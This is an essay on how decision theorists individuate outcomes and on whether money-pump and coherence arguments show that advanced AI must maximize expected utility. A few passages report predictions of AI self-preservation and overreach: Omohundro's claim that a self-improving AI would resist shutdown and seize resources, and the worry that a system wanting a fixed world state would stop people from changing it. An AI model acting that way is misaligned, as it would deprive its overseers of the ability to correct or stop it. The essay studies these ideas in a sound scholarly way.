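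Mamou (2017), in *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory*, argues against the test with two variations on the Maurice example. Mauricette prefers mountaineering to staying at home because she loves skiing, and Rome to mountaineering because she loves the city. But she prefers staying at home to Rome, because going to Rome when she could have stayed at home makes her homesick. Her preferences are circular and seem as reasonable as Maurice's, yet nothing in the story suggests that she prefers staying at home after refusing Rome to mountaineering. So someone can be rational without giving the answer that cleared Maurice. Alanis is like Mauricette, except that she does prefer staying at home after refusing Rome to mountaineering. Mamou thinks her answer isn't enough to clear her, because the question has little to do with what makes her preferences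 circular.

These cases show that we cannot rely on a single question. If we split Rome instead of home, Mauricette's ranking becomes Rome without homesickness, mountaineering, home, and Rome with homesickness, which is transitive. But to be sure of splitting the right option, we would have to split them all. With ten options, this gives 90 outcomes and 4,005 pairs of outcomes, only 45 of which the person could face. Mamou finds it implausible that Maurice should have to evaluate choices he can never face before he can claim to be rational. Dreier could answer that a person's preferences can be transitive without her having checked them all, just as her beliefs can be consistent without her having compared every pair. An observer would still have to ask many questions to find out whether her preferences are transitive.

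### Complete descriptions

Mamou's own proposal applies at an earlier stage, when the choice is described. Decision theorists assume that the description of a choice includes everything that matters to the agent. A textbook bet on the color of a ball leaves out the beauty of the color because we are supposed to care only about the money. Mamou argues that Maurice can describe his situation with three outcomes or with four, but he cannot claim that both descriptions contain exactly what matters to him. His preferences are inconsistent if the description with three is complete, but not if he needs four.

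On this view, decision theory doesn't determine which description is right, so Broome was wrong to think that a moderate Humean must have a rule for splitting outcomes. Mamou proposes a separate theory of how to represent decisions. If one theory both represented decisions and evaluated them, we could blame any apparent inconsistency on a bad description and would never find that someone had decided badly. We could excuse even the people who gambled rather than accept 400 deaths, because they might not think of "being saved" and "not dying" as the same thing.

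Filipović replies that Herb also cares which shares are on offer together, so his complete description has four outcomes and he passes the consistency test. If the separate theory excluded that concern, it would need a standard other than Herb's interests, and Mamou's proposal would no longer be what makes inconsistency possible.

But whether Herb passes depends on whether a higher return is his only objective, which his story leaves open. He is inconsistent if it is, as Filipović stipulates, because his complete description then has three outcomes. If he also cares about the pairings for their own sake, the description has four outcomes and his choices are consistent.

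A reason for ranking an option in two places need not split it into two options, contrary to what Filipović supposed. I may compare different pairs of options by different standards without caring which pair I face. Boris might choose home over Rome to avoid boredom, Rome over mountaineering to avoid danger, and mountaineering over home to get some exercise. He has a reason for every choice, but none is a reason to prefer staying home when the alternative is Rome to staying home when the alternative is mountaineering, or the reverse.

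It may be difficult to find out what someone's complete description contains. Baccelli and Mongin distinguish whether a person recognizes the theorist's distinction between outcomes from whether she ranks them as he supposes. A guest, for example, may know what politeness recommends and ignore it. Baccelli and Mongin doubt that we would learn much by asking someone with Allais's preferences whether winning nothing is a different outcome in each of Allais's two choices, since the theorist made up the distinction and she may not understand it. She could more easily tell us that she would have regretted losing a guaranteed prize, but regret might affect her preferences in several ways.

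### Properties and interpretation

Pettit (1991), in *Decision Theory and Folk Psychology*, held that people want an option because of its properties. John wants to go to the movies tonight, for example, but dislikes that going would disappoint his mother, who hoped to spend the evening with him. Pettit concluded that decision theory depends on folk psychology, our everyday way of understanding people through their beliefs and desires, to determine which outcomes count as the same. In the version of his view that Baccelli and Mongin discuss, we should distinguish two outcomes only if they differ in properties that the agent desires or wants to avoid.

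Baccelli and Mongin doubt that this differs from asking what the agent prefers, since the properties are the reasons for her preferences. One difference is that the same properties can occur in new situations. Suppose boredom, fear and cowardice account for all of Maurice's preferences, and his choices show that he minds boredom least and cowardice most. If home, Rome and mountaineering are all on offer, we can predict that he will go to Rome, because mountaineering would frighten him and staying at home would be cowardly when he could have gone to the mountains. If he stays at home instead, our explanation was wrong or incomplete. We could rescue it by adding another property, but we would have to change what we had said about Maurice. Herb's feelings about pairs of shares support no such prediction, because we can't infer from them how he feels when all three are available.

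Thoma similarly holds that we reach satisfactory everyday explanations by inferring the more fundamental attitudes behind a pattern of preferences. Such an explanation can cover choices that nobody has yet observed.

Filipović tries to show that the property account is too permissive as well. He supposes that Herb thinks shares in Italian carmakers will do worse than German ones because Italy was subordinate to Germany in the Second World War. This seems a silly reason to split Fiat into two outcomes, but it is a belief about returns, and even Hume allowed us to criticize a preference that rests on a false belief. Such beliefs also could not make Herb's cyclic preferences consistent, since the expected returns of the three shares are three numbers, which cannot be ranked in a cycle. If Herb simply dislikes owning an Italian company when he could have owned a German one, then the property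 account does not count him as inconsistent.

Other philosophers have put the limits on the interpreter. Donald Davidson's principle of charity holds that we can attribute beliefs and desires to people only if we find them largely rational, and he included the axioms of decision theory among the standards we use. Baccelli and Mongin allow a modest use of this principle when asking the person would be impractical or unnecessary. For example, a guest in Sen's story accepts tea but stays away when the host also offers cocaine, and her reason is clear enough without asking.

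Charity on its own makes the original problem worse. If we should always prefer the interpretation on which a person is consistent, we should always split the outcomes, and then Boris and Herb both count as consistent. Besides charity, David Lewis required the interpretation to attribute reasonably natural desires. For example, we should suppose that someone wants a long life, not that he wants a long life unless he was born on a Monday, and in that case a life that lasts an even number of weeks. Susan Hurley similarly argued that consistency requirements are empty unless something limits the desires we may attribute.

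For Maurice, charity and naturalness support the same interpretation, because the wish not to be a coward is familiar and makes his preferences consistent. For Herb they conflict. The natural interpretation is that he wants a good return and chooses badly, while the charitable one is that he has odd desires about pairings and chooses well. Neither consideration always outweighs the other, but more evidence could help. If Herb also avoided newspapers that list Fiat next to Volkswagen, and paid to keep the two out of the same portfolio, the odd desires would start to seem the better explanation.

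An interpreter who prefers natural desires may simply be using his knowledge that most people care more about money than about which shares appear together, rather than judging Herb's ends. Those who follow Lewis more closely hold that what a person wants depends partly on which interpretation of him is best, so standards of reasonableness help settle the facts about his desires. Even so, these standards do not imply that Herb ought to be indifferent between his Fiats, only that it takes more to show that he isn't. Mongin (2018) credits Lewis with the thesis that decision theory is nothing but folk psychology in formal language, and rejects it as too simple.

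### Does a rule make the axioms worth having?

Roberto Fumagalli defended decision theory against the charge that redescription makes it trivial, and assessed several criteria for individuating options. Filipović comments that, for the purpose of judging people's rationality, Fumagalli's answers differ little from Broome's or Mamou's. The triviality charge is fair against someone who allows any redescription, and adopting a criterion answers it. But Broome's criterion requires defending a judgment about what is worth caring about, and Mamou's requires accepting that Herb may be rational.

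Baccelli and Mongin describe a different kind of triviality, which can remain even when everyone agrees that a redescription is justified. Once we split Maurice's home into two outcomes, transitivity permits his three choices, but we can't use it to infer any one of them from the other two. They think a successful redescription should turn a counterexample into a confirmation, so that some of the person's preferences, together with the axiom, imply the rest.

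They also complain that theorists often redescribe only the outcomes that cause trouble. In Allais's example, these theorists count regret only when someone refuses a certain $2,400 and wins nothing. But someone who takes the $2,400 and then learns that she would have won $2,500 may also feel regret. Suppose this regret lowers her utility by just 0.03 on the earlier scale, where the certain $2,400 was worth 1 and the gamble 0.993. Since the gamble would have paid $2,500 in 33% of cases, the certain option is now worth 1 − 0.33 × 0.03 = 0.990, and she should take the gamble. Baccelli and Mongin found that when they used existing theories of regret and disappointment to complete the redescription, they could either preserve the axiom or reproduce Allais's preferences, but not both.

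This discipline constrains the theorist without judging anyone's ends. If a theorist says that a person cares about regret, he has to count regret wherever she would feel it. Schwarz is not persuaded, because he wants a general account of how goals, beliefs and behavior are connected, and any limit on what people may care about would make it less general. He accepts that any behavior fits his model.

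### Giving up transitivity in some cases

Filipović thinks that any rule for splitting outcomes is too lax if the agent's own interests decide what counts as a difference, and that if something else decides, the rule needs a justification beyond consistency. What counts as cowardly also depends on the setting, so two people could have the same preferences for the same reasons, yet only one of them be rational.

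Filipović would rather not split outcomes according to the available alternatives. He describes outcomes as things that a person can choose, exchange and end up with regardless of the alternatives. Their history may still matter, so $100 that someone stole can differ from $100 that someone gave her. But staying at home is the same outcome whatever else Maurice could have done, so his preferences are circular. Filipović concludes that circular preferences can be rational and that transitivity is a requirement only in some domains.

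Filipović draws on the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, who judges rules for choosing by how well they work in a given environment. If all three of Maurice's options are acceptable to him, he could take the first acceptable one that comes along and never go around the circle. The same rule would stop Herb from going around his, so it does not distinguish the two. But if we judge the rule by how well it serves Herb's aim, it may do badly, because the first acceptable share need not have the highest return. Filipović also mentions accuracy, frugality and efficiency as criteria, and admits that it is an open question why we should use these criteria.

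Schwarz objects to limiting outcomes to commodities, because a person may care about what is left for others or about what else was available. Filipović can accept that Maurice ranks his outcomes for such reasons. But a utility function over three outcomes still cannot represent someone who ranks them in a circle, so Filipović has to give up representing Maurice with such a function.

### Judging ends and finding out about agents

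Much of the disagreement about Herb disappears if we distinguish a Herb who wants only a higher return from one who minds the pairings for their own sake.

| Proposal | Herb wants only a return | Herb minds the pairings | What decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broome's two rules | Inconsistent | At fault, if the pairings are not worth minding | What is worth caring about |
| Dreier's hypothetical choices | Inconsistent | Consistent, if his answers fit one ranking | What he would prefer |
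| Mamou's complete description | Inconsistent | Consistent | What matters to him |
| Pettit's properties | Inconsistent | Consistent, if he dislikes some property of the pairings | Which properties he wants |
| Charity with naturalness | Inconsistent | Consistent, but we need more evidence that he minds them | The best interpretation of everything he does |
| Filipović's coarse outcomes | Circular, and probably irrational | Circular, and perhaps rational | Which way of choosing works well for him |

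Dreier's, Mamou's and Pettit's proposals make inconsistency possible using only facts about the agent. The Herb who wants only a return violates transitivity, as Boris does. Charity and naturalness are also used to identify what the agent wants, although on Lewis's view what the agent wants depends partly on a standard of reasonableness. Only Broome's rules require us to judge which differences are worth caring about. These rules still require less than Korsgaard asked for, since a person can obey them without having any particular end.

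Filipović objects that the proposals relying on facts about Herb are too lax, because under them he is not inconsistent if he cares about the pairings. A Humean can accept this result, because she does not judge what people care about.

But none of the factual proposals overturns Broome's conclusion in *Can a Humean be moderate?* that a moderate Humean has to allow any pattern of preferences that people can act on. To condemn a pattern of choices whatever the chooser cares about, she would have to judge, as Broome does, that some differences are not worth caring about.

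## Do arguments from exploitation show that advanced AI must maximize expected utility?

The rules for individuating outcomes were meant to tell us when someone's preferences are inconsistent. Some writers on AI also predict that advanced systems won't have inconsistent preferences, because inconsistency leaves an agent open to exploitation. If Herb acted on his circular preferences, another trader could offer him a series of swaps that left him with the same shares and less money. These writers argue that a capable system would not let this happen.

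### The argument from exploitation

Omohundro (2007), in *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence*, claimed that self-improving systems would all come to resemble the rational agent of von Neumann's economics. In a 2008 talk, posted as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he explained that this is because an agent that does not behave as if it maximizes expected utility is open to exploitation, which means losing resources for no benefit "according to its own values." For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will waste time and energy driving in circles.

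Agents with weaknesses like this already lose out in markets and natural selection, but only when some competitor is exploiting the weakness. Omohundro thought that a self-improving AI would look for all its weaknesses and remove as many as its resources allowed. It would become a rational economic agent and would protect its utility function. He expected even a chess-playing robot of this kind to resist being switched off and to take resources from others.

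Put briefly, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. An agent that we cannot represent as maximizing expected utility is liable to choose dominated strategies.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI systems will not choose dominated strategies.
3. So we will be able to represent sufficiently advanced AI systems as maximizing expected utility.

A strategy is dominated if some other available strategy is better in at least one respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Yudkowsky (2019), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, gives the example of Alice, who starts with eight apples and an orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, and then another orange for three apples. She now has five apples and an orange. Her first trade makes sense only if an orange is worth at least four apples to her, and her second only if it is worth no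 more than two. If she values apples, she would have done better not to trade at all, whatever an orange is worth to her.

Yudkowsky also describes a way to take money from people with Allais's preferences. Suppose someone prefers a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefers a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. We show her a switch set to A and tell her that we will toss a coin. On heads she gets nothing. On tails she gets $1 million if the switch is at A, or a 90% chance of $5 million if it is at B. Before the toss, the switch gives her a choice between a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of $5 million, so she pays a cent to move it to B. If the coin lands tails, she now prefers the certain $1 million and pays a cent to move the switch back. If she had left it alone, she would have saved one cent on heads and two on tails.

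Yudkowsky called these examples intuitive arguments that a theorem ought to exist, and did not claim they proved one. He accepted that perfect coherence usually requires too much computation, but thought we would not be able to spot the remaining mistakes of an AI much smarter than us.

### Three trades and three cents

Suppose a trading program will pay a cent to exchange an apple for a banana, a cent to exchange a banana for a cherry, and a cent to exchange a cherry for an apple. It starts with an apple, makes all three trades, and ends up with an apple and three cents less.

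If outcomes are final holdings, no utility function fits these trades. Let *a*, *b* and *c* be the utilities of the three fruits and *m* > 0 the utility of a cent. The program makes the first trade only if *b* − *m* > *a*, the second only if *c* − *m* > *b*, and the third only if *a* − *m* > *c*. Adding the three inequalities gives −3*m* > 0, which is impossible. The strategy is also dominated, since the program could have kept its apple and its three cents.

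A program that knew all three offers in advance could avoid being exploited. It would know that if it bought the cherry, it would then buy the apple, paying two more cents in total to end up with an apple. Since it prefers the banana to the apple, it would stop after one trade. Johan Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) contains more elaborate pumps, meant to exploit even agents that know every offer in advance.

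We can also treat outcomes as whole histories. If the trader makes each offer only after the program has accepted the previous one, there are four possible histories:

| What the program does | What it holds at the end | Cents paid | Utility of the history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the apple | Apple | 0 | 0 |
| Trades once | Banana | 1 | 1 |
| Trades twice | Cherry | 2 | 2 |
| Trades three times | Apple | 3 | 3 |

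According to the last column, each trade makes the program better off, and no strategy is better than making all three. The program pays three cents for the history it likes best, much as Arnold paid dollars to go around the spa. *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales 2023) removes a similar circle by adding dates. An agent can value a banana above an apple at one time and an apple above a carrot at a later time without contradicting itself.

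The program makes the same trades on either description. They are a loss only if we have already decided that an apple it bought back is the same outcome as an apple it kept, apart from the money. The axioms don't require this, so the pump cannot establish how to count outcomes.

Yudkowsky made some of these assumptions explicit. In a note, he says that his version of the money pump assumes an agent that prefers more money to less, and he allows that someone might prefer some particular apples to others. He also considers a person with Allais's preferences who says she values the feeling of certainty. He replies that caring about the feeling isn't mathematically improper, but that it would be unwise to give up a chance at millions of dollars for one minute of it. The advice is sensible, but it relies on a judgment about what is worth caring about, and Broome thought we could not avoid such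 judgments.

AI Impacts points out that even an agent that keeps track of its money could conclude that losing it was good, because the loss is equivalent to a set of exchanges that were each good. We would naturally say that a program built to trade fruit cares about fruit and money, and that the loss is real, but we would be relying on what we know about the program rather than on the money pump.

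### Are there any coherence theorems?

The philosopher Elliott Thornley, posting as EJT, argued in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that the first premise is false even if we agree that outcomes are final holdings. People who defend the premise usually cite one of several well-known results, and he examined what each one establishes.

| Result | What it establishes | Why it does not support the premise |
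|---|---|---|
| The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, and Bolker and Jeffrey | We can represent an agent as maximizing expected utility if its preferences satisfy certain axioms | They are not about dominated strategies |
| Dutch book arguments | An agent whose degrees of belief violate the laws of probability will accept bets that guarantee a loss | They constrain beliefs, not preferences |
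| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that meet certain conditions work like probabilities | It also concerns only beliefs |
| The complete class theorem | A policy is undominated if and only if it maximizes expected utility for some assignment of probabilities | It assumes that preferences are complete and transitive |

Money pumps concern dominated strategies, but they are not theorems, because each relies on assumptions about how agents choose. Thornley traced the mistaken premise to a 2007 paper in which, he said, Omohundro overlooked completeness and continuity. Completeness matters most to Thornley's objection because Gustafsson's money pumps for the other three axioms assume it.

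Thornley pointed out that an agent can lack a preference between two options in two ways, which challenges the idea that revealed preference theory makes completeness automatic. Suppose a collector has no preference between a Fabergé egg and her wedding album. If she is indifferent, she will prefer the egg once we add a dollar to it. If she still has no preference after we add the dollar, she has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and her preferences are incomplete.

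A pump for incomplete preferences, due to the philosopher Ruth Chang, uses three options: A is the egg with a dollar, A− is the egg alone, and B is the album. The collector prefers A to A− but has a gap between each of them and B. She starts with A. A trader offers her B for A, and she may accept, since she does not prefer A to B. He then offers her A− for B, and again she may accept. If she makes both trades, she ends up with the egg alone when she could have kept the egg and the dollar.

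Her preferences permit these trades but do not require them. Thornley's collector follows the rule of never choosing an option worse than one she has already turned down. Once she has given up A for B, she cannot take A− under this rule, so she keeps B. This goes against none of her preferences, because she does not prefer A− to B.

He argued that the rule never forces an agent to act against its preferences if the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent turned down X and now has to choose between Y and Z. The rule forces it to act against its preferences only if Y is forbidden for being worse than X, and the remaining option, Z, is worse than Y. By transitivity, Z is then worse than X too. An agent that knew both later options were worse than X would have taken X.

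One commenter noticed that the rule is too strict when luck is involved. Someone might turn down a safe option for a better gamble, lose, and then be offered a slightly worse version of the safe option. She should take it, but the rule forbids this. Thornley agreed and restricted the rule to cases where the agent has learned nothing new since turning the option down.

As originally worded, the rule also seems to leave a gap. Suppose the collector starts with the egg alone, and the trader will offer to swap it for the album, and then the album for the egg plus a dollar. If she declines the album, she ends up with only the egg when she could have had the dollar too. Thornley raised this case against the researcher John Wentworth, who had suggested that such agents trade only for options they strictly prefer. But declining the album doesn't break Thornley's rule either, because the collector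 has not yet turned down anything better than the egg. She also has to look ahead and not settle for an option when she could still get a better version of it. She can do this without completing her preferences.

### What the critics said

Many replies to the post were about its title. The commenter habryka objected that the theorems plainly exist and concern coherence, and that nobody had claimed they prove every advanced AI will be a perfect maximizer. On this view, a powerful AI could violate the axioms in some tiny matter that never comes up. Thornley answered that he was attacking the weaker claim that every agent we cannot represent as a maximizer will choose a dominated strategy in at least one situation. The collector is a counterexample to that claim.

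Yudkowsky said in the discussion that what matters is whether an agent is dominated, not whether we can represent it in a certain way. He compared Thornley's agent to a rock. The complete class theorem doesn't apply to a rock either, because a rock has no preferences, but that is no objection to the theorem. He wanted a concrete example of a powerful agent that steers the future, does not look like an expected utility maximizer and is not dominated.

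Thornley replied that we can represent a rock as indifferent between all options, which makes its preferences complete. The collector is different because she prefers A to A−. This answers the comparison, but habryka had also asked for a concrete, realistic example of a powerful and economically useful system with incomplete preferences. Another commenter suggested some, including a system for which ranking everything takes too much effort and one that learns to imitate human preferences, which are incomplete.

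Incomplete preferences can also be orderly. Several commenters suggested describing an agent that has them with a set of utility functions instead of a single one, so that it prefers one option to another only if every function ranks that option higher. Suppose one function values the egg at $100 and the album at $150, while another reverses these numbers. The agent then has no preference between the egg and the album, and adding a dollar to the egg does not give it one. Adding $51 does, because the egg and the money are then worth $151 against $150 on the first function and $201 against $100 on the second. This agent would accept $10,000 to exchange one for the other.

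Charlie Steiner argued that each option the collector turns down restricts her later choices, because her rule makes her remember it. After she gives up A for B, she has to act as if she preferred B to A−. An observer who watched her long enough might see choices that fit complete preferences. Thornley agreed that this would happen after a sufficiently wide variety of choices, but said it might take a very long time or never happen.

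Thornley made a larger concession about transitivity. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C but has a gap between A and C. It might choose C over A, then pay a cent to exchange C for B and another cent to exchange B for A. An agent that foresaw these trades would choose A at the start. But Thornley said he had become less convinced that we should expect advanced AI systems to know their trades in advance. If they don't, this pump may give us some reason to expect their preferences to be transitive. By contrast, the collector in the first pump needs no foresight to refuse the egg without the dollar, because she only has to remember that she gave up the dollar.

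### How both claims can be true

Shah's construction seems to contradict Thornley's example. If every policy maximizes some utility function, every agent behaves as if its preferences satisfied all four axioms, including completeness. Yet the collector violates completeness. A commenter named Lucius raised this objection, arguing that decision theory concerns only an agent's outward behavior, so if we can describe the collector's behavior as maximizing a utility function, her preferences are complete, whatever goes on inside her.

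Thornley answered with the example of an agent that pays to exchange vanilla ice cream for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate, and chocolate for vanilla. If its preferences are about flavors, its strategy is dominated and we might expect it to change, but if they are about sequences of trades, its strategy is not dominated and we should not expect it to change. Anyone who uses coherence arguments to predict what agents will do therefore has to say what the agents' preferences are about.

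Whether the collector violates completeness depends on the answer to the same question. Suppose that on Monday she trades the egg and a dollar for the album and then, following her rule, refuses to trade the album for the egg alone. On Tuesday someone who has never mentioned a dollar offers her the egg or the album, and she takes the egg. If outcomes are final holdings, she chose the album over the egg on Monday and the egg over the album on Tuesday. She isn't indifferent between them, since adding a dollar to the egg doesn't make her prefer it to the album, so she has a preferential gap.

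If outcomes include what she turned down, we can rank everything from best to worst:

1. the egg, when nobody had offered the dollar
2. the album
3. the egg with a dollar
4. the egg, after turning down the dollar

All her choices fit this ranking, which is complete and transitive. We have counted the egg as two different outcomes, as we did earlier with Maurice's home. If she chose differently on Wednesday, we could divide the outcomes again.

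| | Outcomes are final holdings | Outcomes are whole histories |
|---|---|---|
| The fruit-trading program | Circular preferences and a loss of three cents | A consistent ranking and no loss |
| The collector | Incomplete preferences and no loss | Complete preferences and no loss |
| Whose behavior can violate the axioms? | Some agents' | No agent's |

The argument from exploitation needs a single way of counting outcomes on which agents that violate the axioms lose something. If outcomes are histories, Shah is right that nobody's behavior violates the axioms, so there is nothing for an AI to correct. If outcomes are holdings, some agents do lose, but Thornley is right that the collector loses nothing even though it doesn't maximize expected utility. Someone who answers Thornley by redescribing the collector's outcomes has to allow the same move for the fruit-trading program, whose loss of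 three cents was the best evidence that incoherence leads to losses.

### Would a capable system remove its weaknesses?

The second premise, that advanced systems will avoid exploitation, needs its own defense even if we agree about outcomes. Bales examines both this premise and the claim that a money pump supports each axiom.

He thinks this claim fails for continuity, the axiom that some mixture of a better and a worse option is as good as the one in between. Imagine an agent that would pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of some disaster, and the same penny to avoid a 1% risk, a 0.1% risk, and so on without limit. This may be strange, but the agent gets a lower risk of disaster for its penny, so its loss is not guaranteed. An AI that assigned infinite disvalue to infinitely many people suffering might behave this way.

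Unlike Thornley, Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness succeeds for his purposes, though he doesn't argue the point in detail. He is modeling how systems behave and treats preferences as dispositions to choose.

The case for the second premise is that people will put enormous effort into making AI systems competent, and exploitable systems are less competent. Bales doubts that this effort would remove every weakness. Company boards face fierce competition, yet many decide by majority vote, which can produce a circle even if each director is consistent. Suppose three directors rank options X, Y and Z as follows:

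- first director: Z, X, Y
- second director: X, Y, Z
- third director: Y, Z, X

On a three-member board, two members can prefer X to Y, two Y to Z, and two Z to X, so the majority's preferences form a cycle. Boards still vote, presumably because nobody exploits such cycles often enough to matter or because voting has other advantages.

An AI that could be exploited in theory loses nothing unless somebody exploits it. The exploiter would have to know the AI's preferences, want to take advantage of them, and control whatever the AI wants to trade for. In practice, people usually exploit one another through lies, threats, economic power or better information, and even perfectly consistent preferences don't protect against these. An AI might gain more from learning about financial markets than from checking whether its preferences are cyclic.

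Consistency also has drawbacks. Fully maximizing expected utility over a detailed model of the world is computationally intractable, although approximating it may not be. And an AI with circular preferences might not want a successor without them. Suppose the fruit-trading program could build a new program that ranked cherries above bananas and bananas above apples. The new program would pay to swap an apple for a cherry, but the old one prefers apples to cherries, so by its preferences the new program would be paying for a worse fruit.

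Omohundro said that a system would remove its weaknesses only if doing so did not take too many resources. If we take that condition seriously, we should expect much less of this than he did. AI Impacts adds that the system must be able to detect the weakness and be in a position to change its own preferences. These conditions still allow some pressure toward consistency, but it may be too weak to matter much. Bales similarly concludes that this pressure will probably bring AI systems closer to maximizing expected utility, particularly in situations they often meet and where someone is likely to exploit them.

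He adds that, for the reason Shah gave, we could not predict what advanced AI would do even if it behaved exactly like an expected utility maximizer. We would first need to know which utility functions such systems are likely to have.

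## What must be assumed about an AI system's preferences before coherence predicts anything?

We may not need to know much about an AI system's utility function to predict something about its behavior. Shah's function fits the twitching robot only because it can give a different value to every history. If we could assume that an AI system cares about how the world turns out and not how it got there, we could rule out functions like his.

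### States, histories and a round trip

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is about preferences over outcomes, and it holds whatever we choose to call an outcome. An outcome can be a whole history, as in Shah's construction, or a world state, meaning how the world is at one moment. Shah noted that allowing only world states is the stronger assumption.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who took up Shah's argument, illustrated the difference between the two with a traveler who pays $50 for each leg of a trip from San Francisco to San Jose, on to Berkeley, and back to San Francisco. If her preferences are about histories, she may have wanted the round trip.

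Suppose instead that a day in each city is worth a fixed amount to her, say 3 in San Francisco, 5 in San Jose and 4 in Berkeley, and that she would rather have more money than less. Going around forever is worth an average of 4 a day, minus the fares, while staying in San Jose is worth 5. No other values would make circling better than staying, because an average is never higher than the largest number in it. If all three cities are worth the same, going around gains her nothing and costs $150 a lap. So if we saw her circle for a year, we could infer that she doesn't have a utility function of this kind. If she does have one, we can predict that she will settle in her favorite city and object to anyone who tries to move her. Writers on AI worry about a similar prediction, since a system that wants the world to be in a certain state has a reason to stop people from changing it.

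A commenter under Shah's post thought that utility functions like the traveler's, which depend only on how long the world spends in each state, would capture everything we care about. Shah disagreed, and gave Ngo the example of someone who wants to play all of a great song. She would not be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely believing she had played the rest, even though her hands, instrument and memories might be the same at that moment as if she had.

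Ngo's own example was an author who wants at least one person to read her book every year for the next thousand years. In any given year, there may be no reliable evidence of whether somebody read it two centuries earlier, because records disappear and people can forge them. Ngo thought that almost everyone cares about histories to some extent, since we care about duties and virtues as well as results. He also mentioned Eric Drexler's proposal to build AI as a set of services that each use limited time and resources. We cannot state such limits by describing a single moment.

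World states can also include too much detail. The traveler returns to San Francisco a day or two older, perhaps sunburned, and with memories of the trip. If these differences count, she has never been in the same state twice, and Ngo concluded that no series of choices could show that her preferences over states are incoherent. Under the laws of physics, the exact state of the universe in principle contains traces of everything that has happened, so we could rewrite a preference for never telling a lie as an immensely complicated preference about the exact state of the world on January 1, 2050.

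| What utility depends on | Can it make endless round trips the best choice? | The cost of assuming it |
|---|---|---|
| Whole histories | Yes | It rules out no behavior |
| Exact world states | Yes, since every return to San Francisco is a new state | It rules out almost no behavior that anyone could observe |
| Coarse world states, such as her city and her money | No | It leaves out the song, the book and kept promises |

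Shah therefore doubted that world states would rescue the argument unless the states were very coarse and recorded only the features that people care about. This is again the problem of individuating outcomes. Broome's rules individuate them by the differences that are worth caring about, but prediction requires knowing which differences the AI system does care about.

### From one choice to a lifetime of them

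Ngo saw another gap between the theorem and the prediction. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms are about an agent's preferences at a single time, among lotteries whose probabilities it knows. Most of these preferences are hypothetical, because only one of the outcomes ever occurs. Yudkowsky's prediction is about the behavior we will observe when an agent acts over a long period without full information, so it needs a definition of coherence for that setting.

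Ngo tried defining an agent as coherent if we can assign rewards to states so that every action we see it take is at least as good as the alternatives. But any agent meets this definition if we give every state the same reward. We could exclude agents that are indifferent to too much, but we would have to decide how much indifference to allow.

Beliefs cause a similar problem. An agent that cannot see everything should take the action that is best according to its beliefs, and an observer has to work out what those beliefs are. Perhaps the traveler thinks a fortune is waiting for her in the next city. Most people would give up this belief after a few laps, but she might have started out believing that the fortune appears only on the fortieth visit. Because we see only a limited number of actions, we can always find starting beliefs that make them sensible. To rule out such beliefs, we have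 to require that starting beliefs be reasonable, and there is no agreement on what makes them so.

With these qualifications, the prediction that advanced agents will look coherent applies only to agents that have reasonable beliefs and are not indifferent to too many things, and only when outcomes are sorted by features people consider important. Ngo observed that mathematics cannot support a claim that relies on terms like "reasonable," "too many" and "important." He preferred to drop formal coherence as a predictor and talk about goal-directedness, which is openly a matter of judgment.

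One commenter tried to save the formal version by counting two histories as the same outcome if no optimizer in our part of the universe is likely to distinguish them. Nobody cares whether a robot twitches in one random sequence or another, so both sequences are the same outcome. A utility function over such outcomes can't favor the sequence the robot happened to produce, though one that is indifferent to everything still fits the robot's behavior. Ngo, following Shah, replied that coherence doesn't help very much if we are already relying on empirical claims about which goals are likely.

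Coherence does help a little with prediction. Once we know that the traveler cares about cities and money, we can infer from transitivity that she will not keep paying to travel in a circle, but we did not learn what she cares about from transitivity.

### A pressure on agents that already want something

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, accepted that any behavior maximizes some utility function. She pointed out that this shows only that coherence rules out no behavior. Coherence may still make some behavior much more likely than other behavior, which is enough for a prediction.

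She also distinguished looking coherent from being coherent. Suppose two couples are sitting in separate parked cars. One couple is enjoying a talk. In the other couple, one person wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. Neither car is moving, but we expect the couple who disagree to settle it eventually and drive off.

Her Assistant-Bot is a program that shops for its owner. It agrees to a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then accepts a dollar off for a membership limited to evenings. The owner now pays $6 for something worse than the $5 membership. Some utility function over histories ranks this sequence above all others. But suppose the program prefers its owner to have a membership, a better membership and more money, and weighs these preferences differently in each comparison. Then it is wasting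 money by its own standards, and it has a reason to change.

Grace thought the change could happen because the agent reforms itself, its makers reform it, or it loses out to more coherent competitors. She expected a reformed agent to resemble the original. For example, suppose a creature will buy or sell a red ball at any price from ten to fifteen blue balls. A trader can buy red balls from it at ten and sell them back at fifteen, gaining five blue balls each time. The obvious repair is to settle on a single price, such as twelve. The creature is unlikely to end up wanting one particular sequence of red and blue balls, or something unrelated to balls.

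On this view, agents that become more coherent usually become more goal-directed too, because they stop working against themselves. Grace compared an incoherent agent to a company that cycles through three chief executives with different views about everything, expanding into textiles one week and trying to cut every side business the next.

She did not claim to know how strong this pressure is. It has not made humans coherent in hundreds of thousands of years, and people still insist on the preferences in Allais's paradox. It may not apply at all to something without preferences. AI Impacts likewise claims only that there is some pressure if a system is at least a little goal-directed to start with.

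In the discussion under Grace's post, Ngo said that this left out the most important thing, which is that we lack an account of what it means for a real agent to be a coherent maximizer in any sense beyond its behavior. Grace had suggested in a footnote that something inside an agent might count as a preference if it tends to produce actions that favor certain outcomes in a range of circumstances. Ngo pointed out that this again defines preferences by behavior.

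Ngo compared expected utility to the health points of video game characters, who die when their points run out. Someone could prove theorems about health points in a certain class of games, and real people do die if they take too much damage, but we still don't know how health points relate to human health. Daniel Kokotajlo answered that it would be a great advance to prove that doctors should triage patients using something like health points. Ngo agreed that this could be useful for triage, but he would not want anyone to design an artificial liver by trying to maximize health points. He thought that people who reason about AI design in terms of utilities make this kind of mistake.

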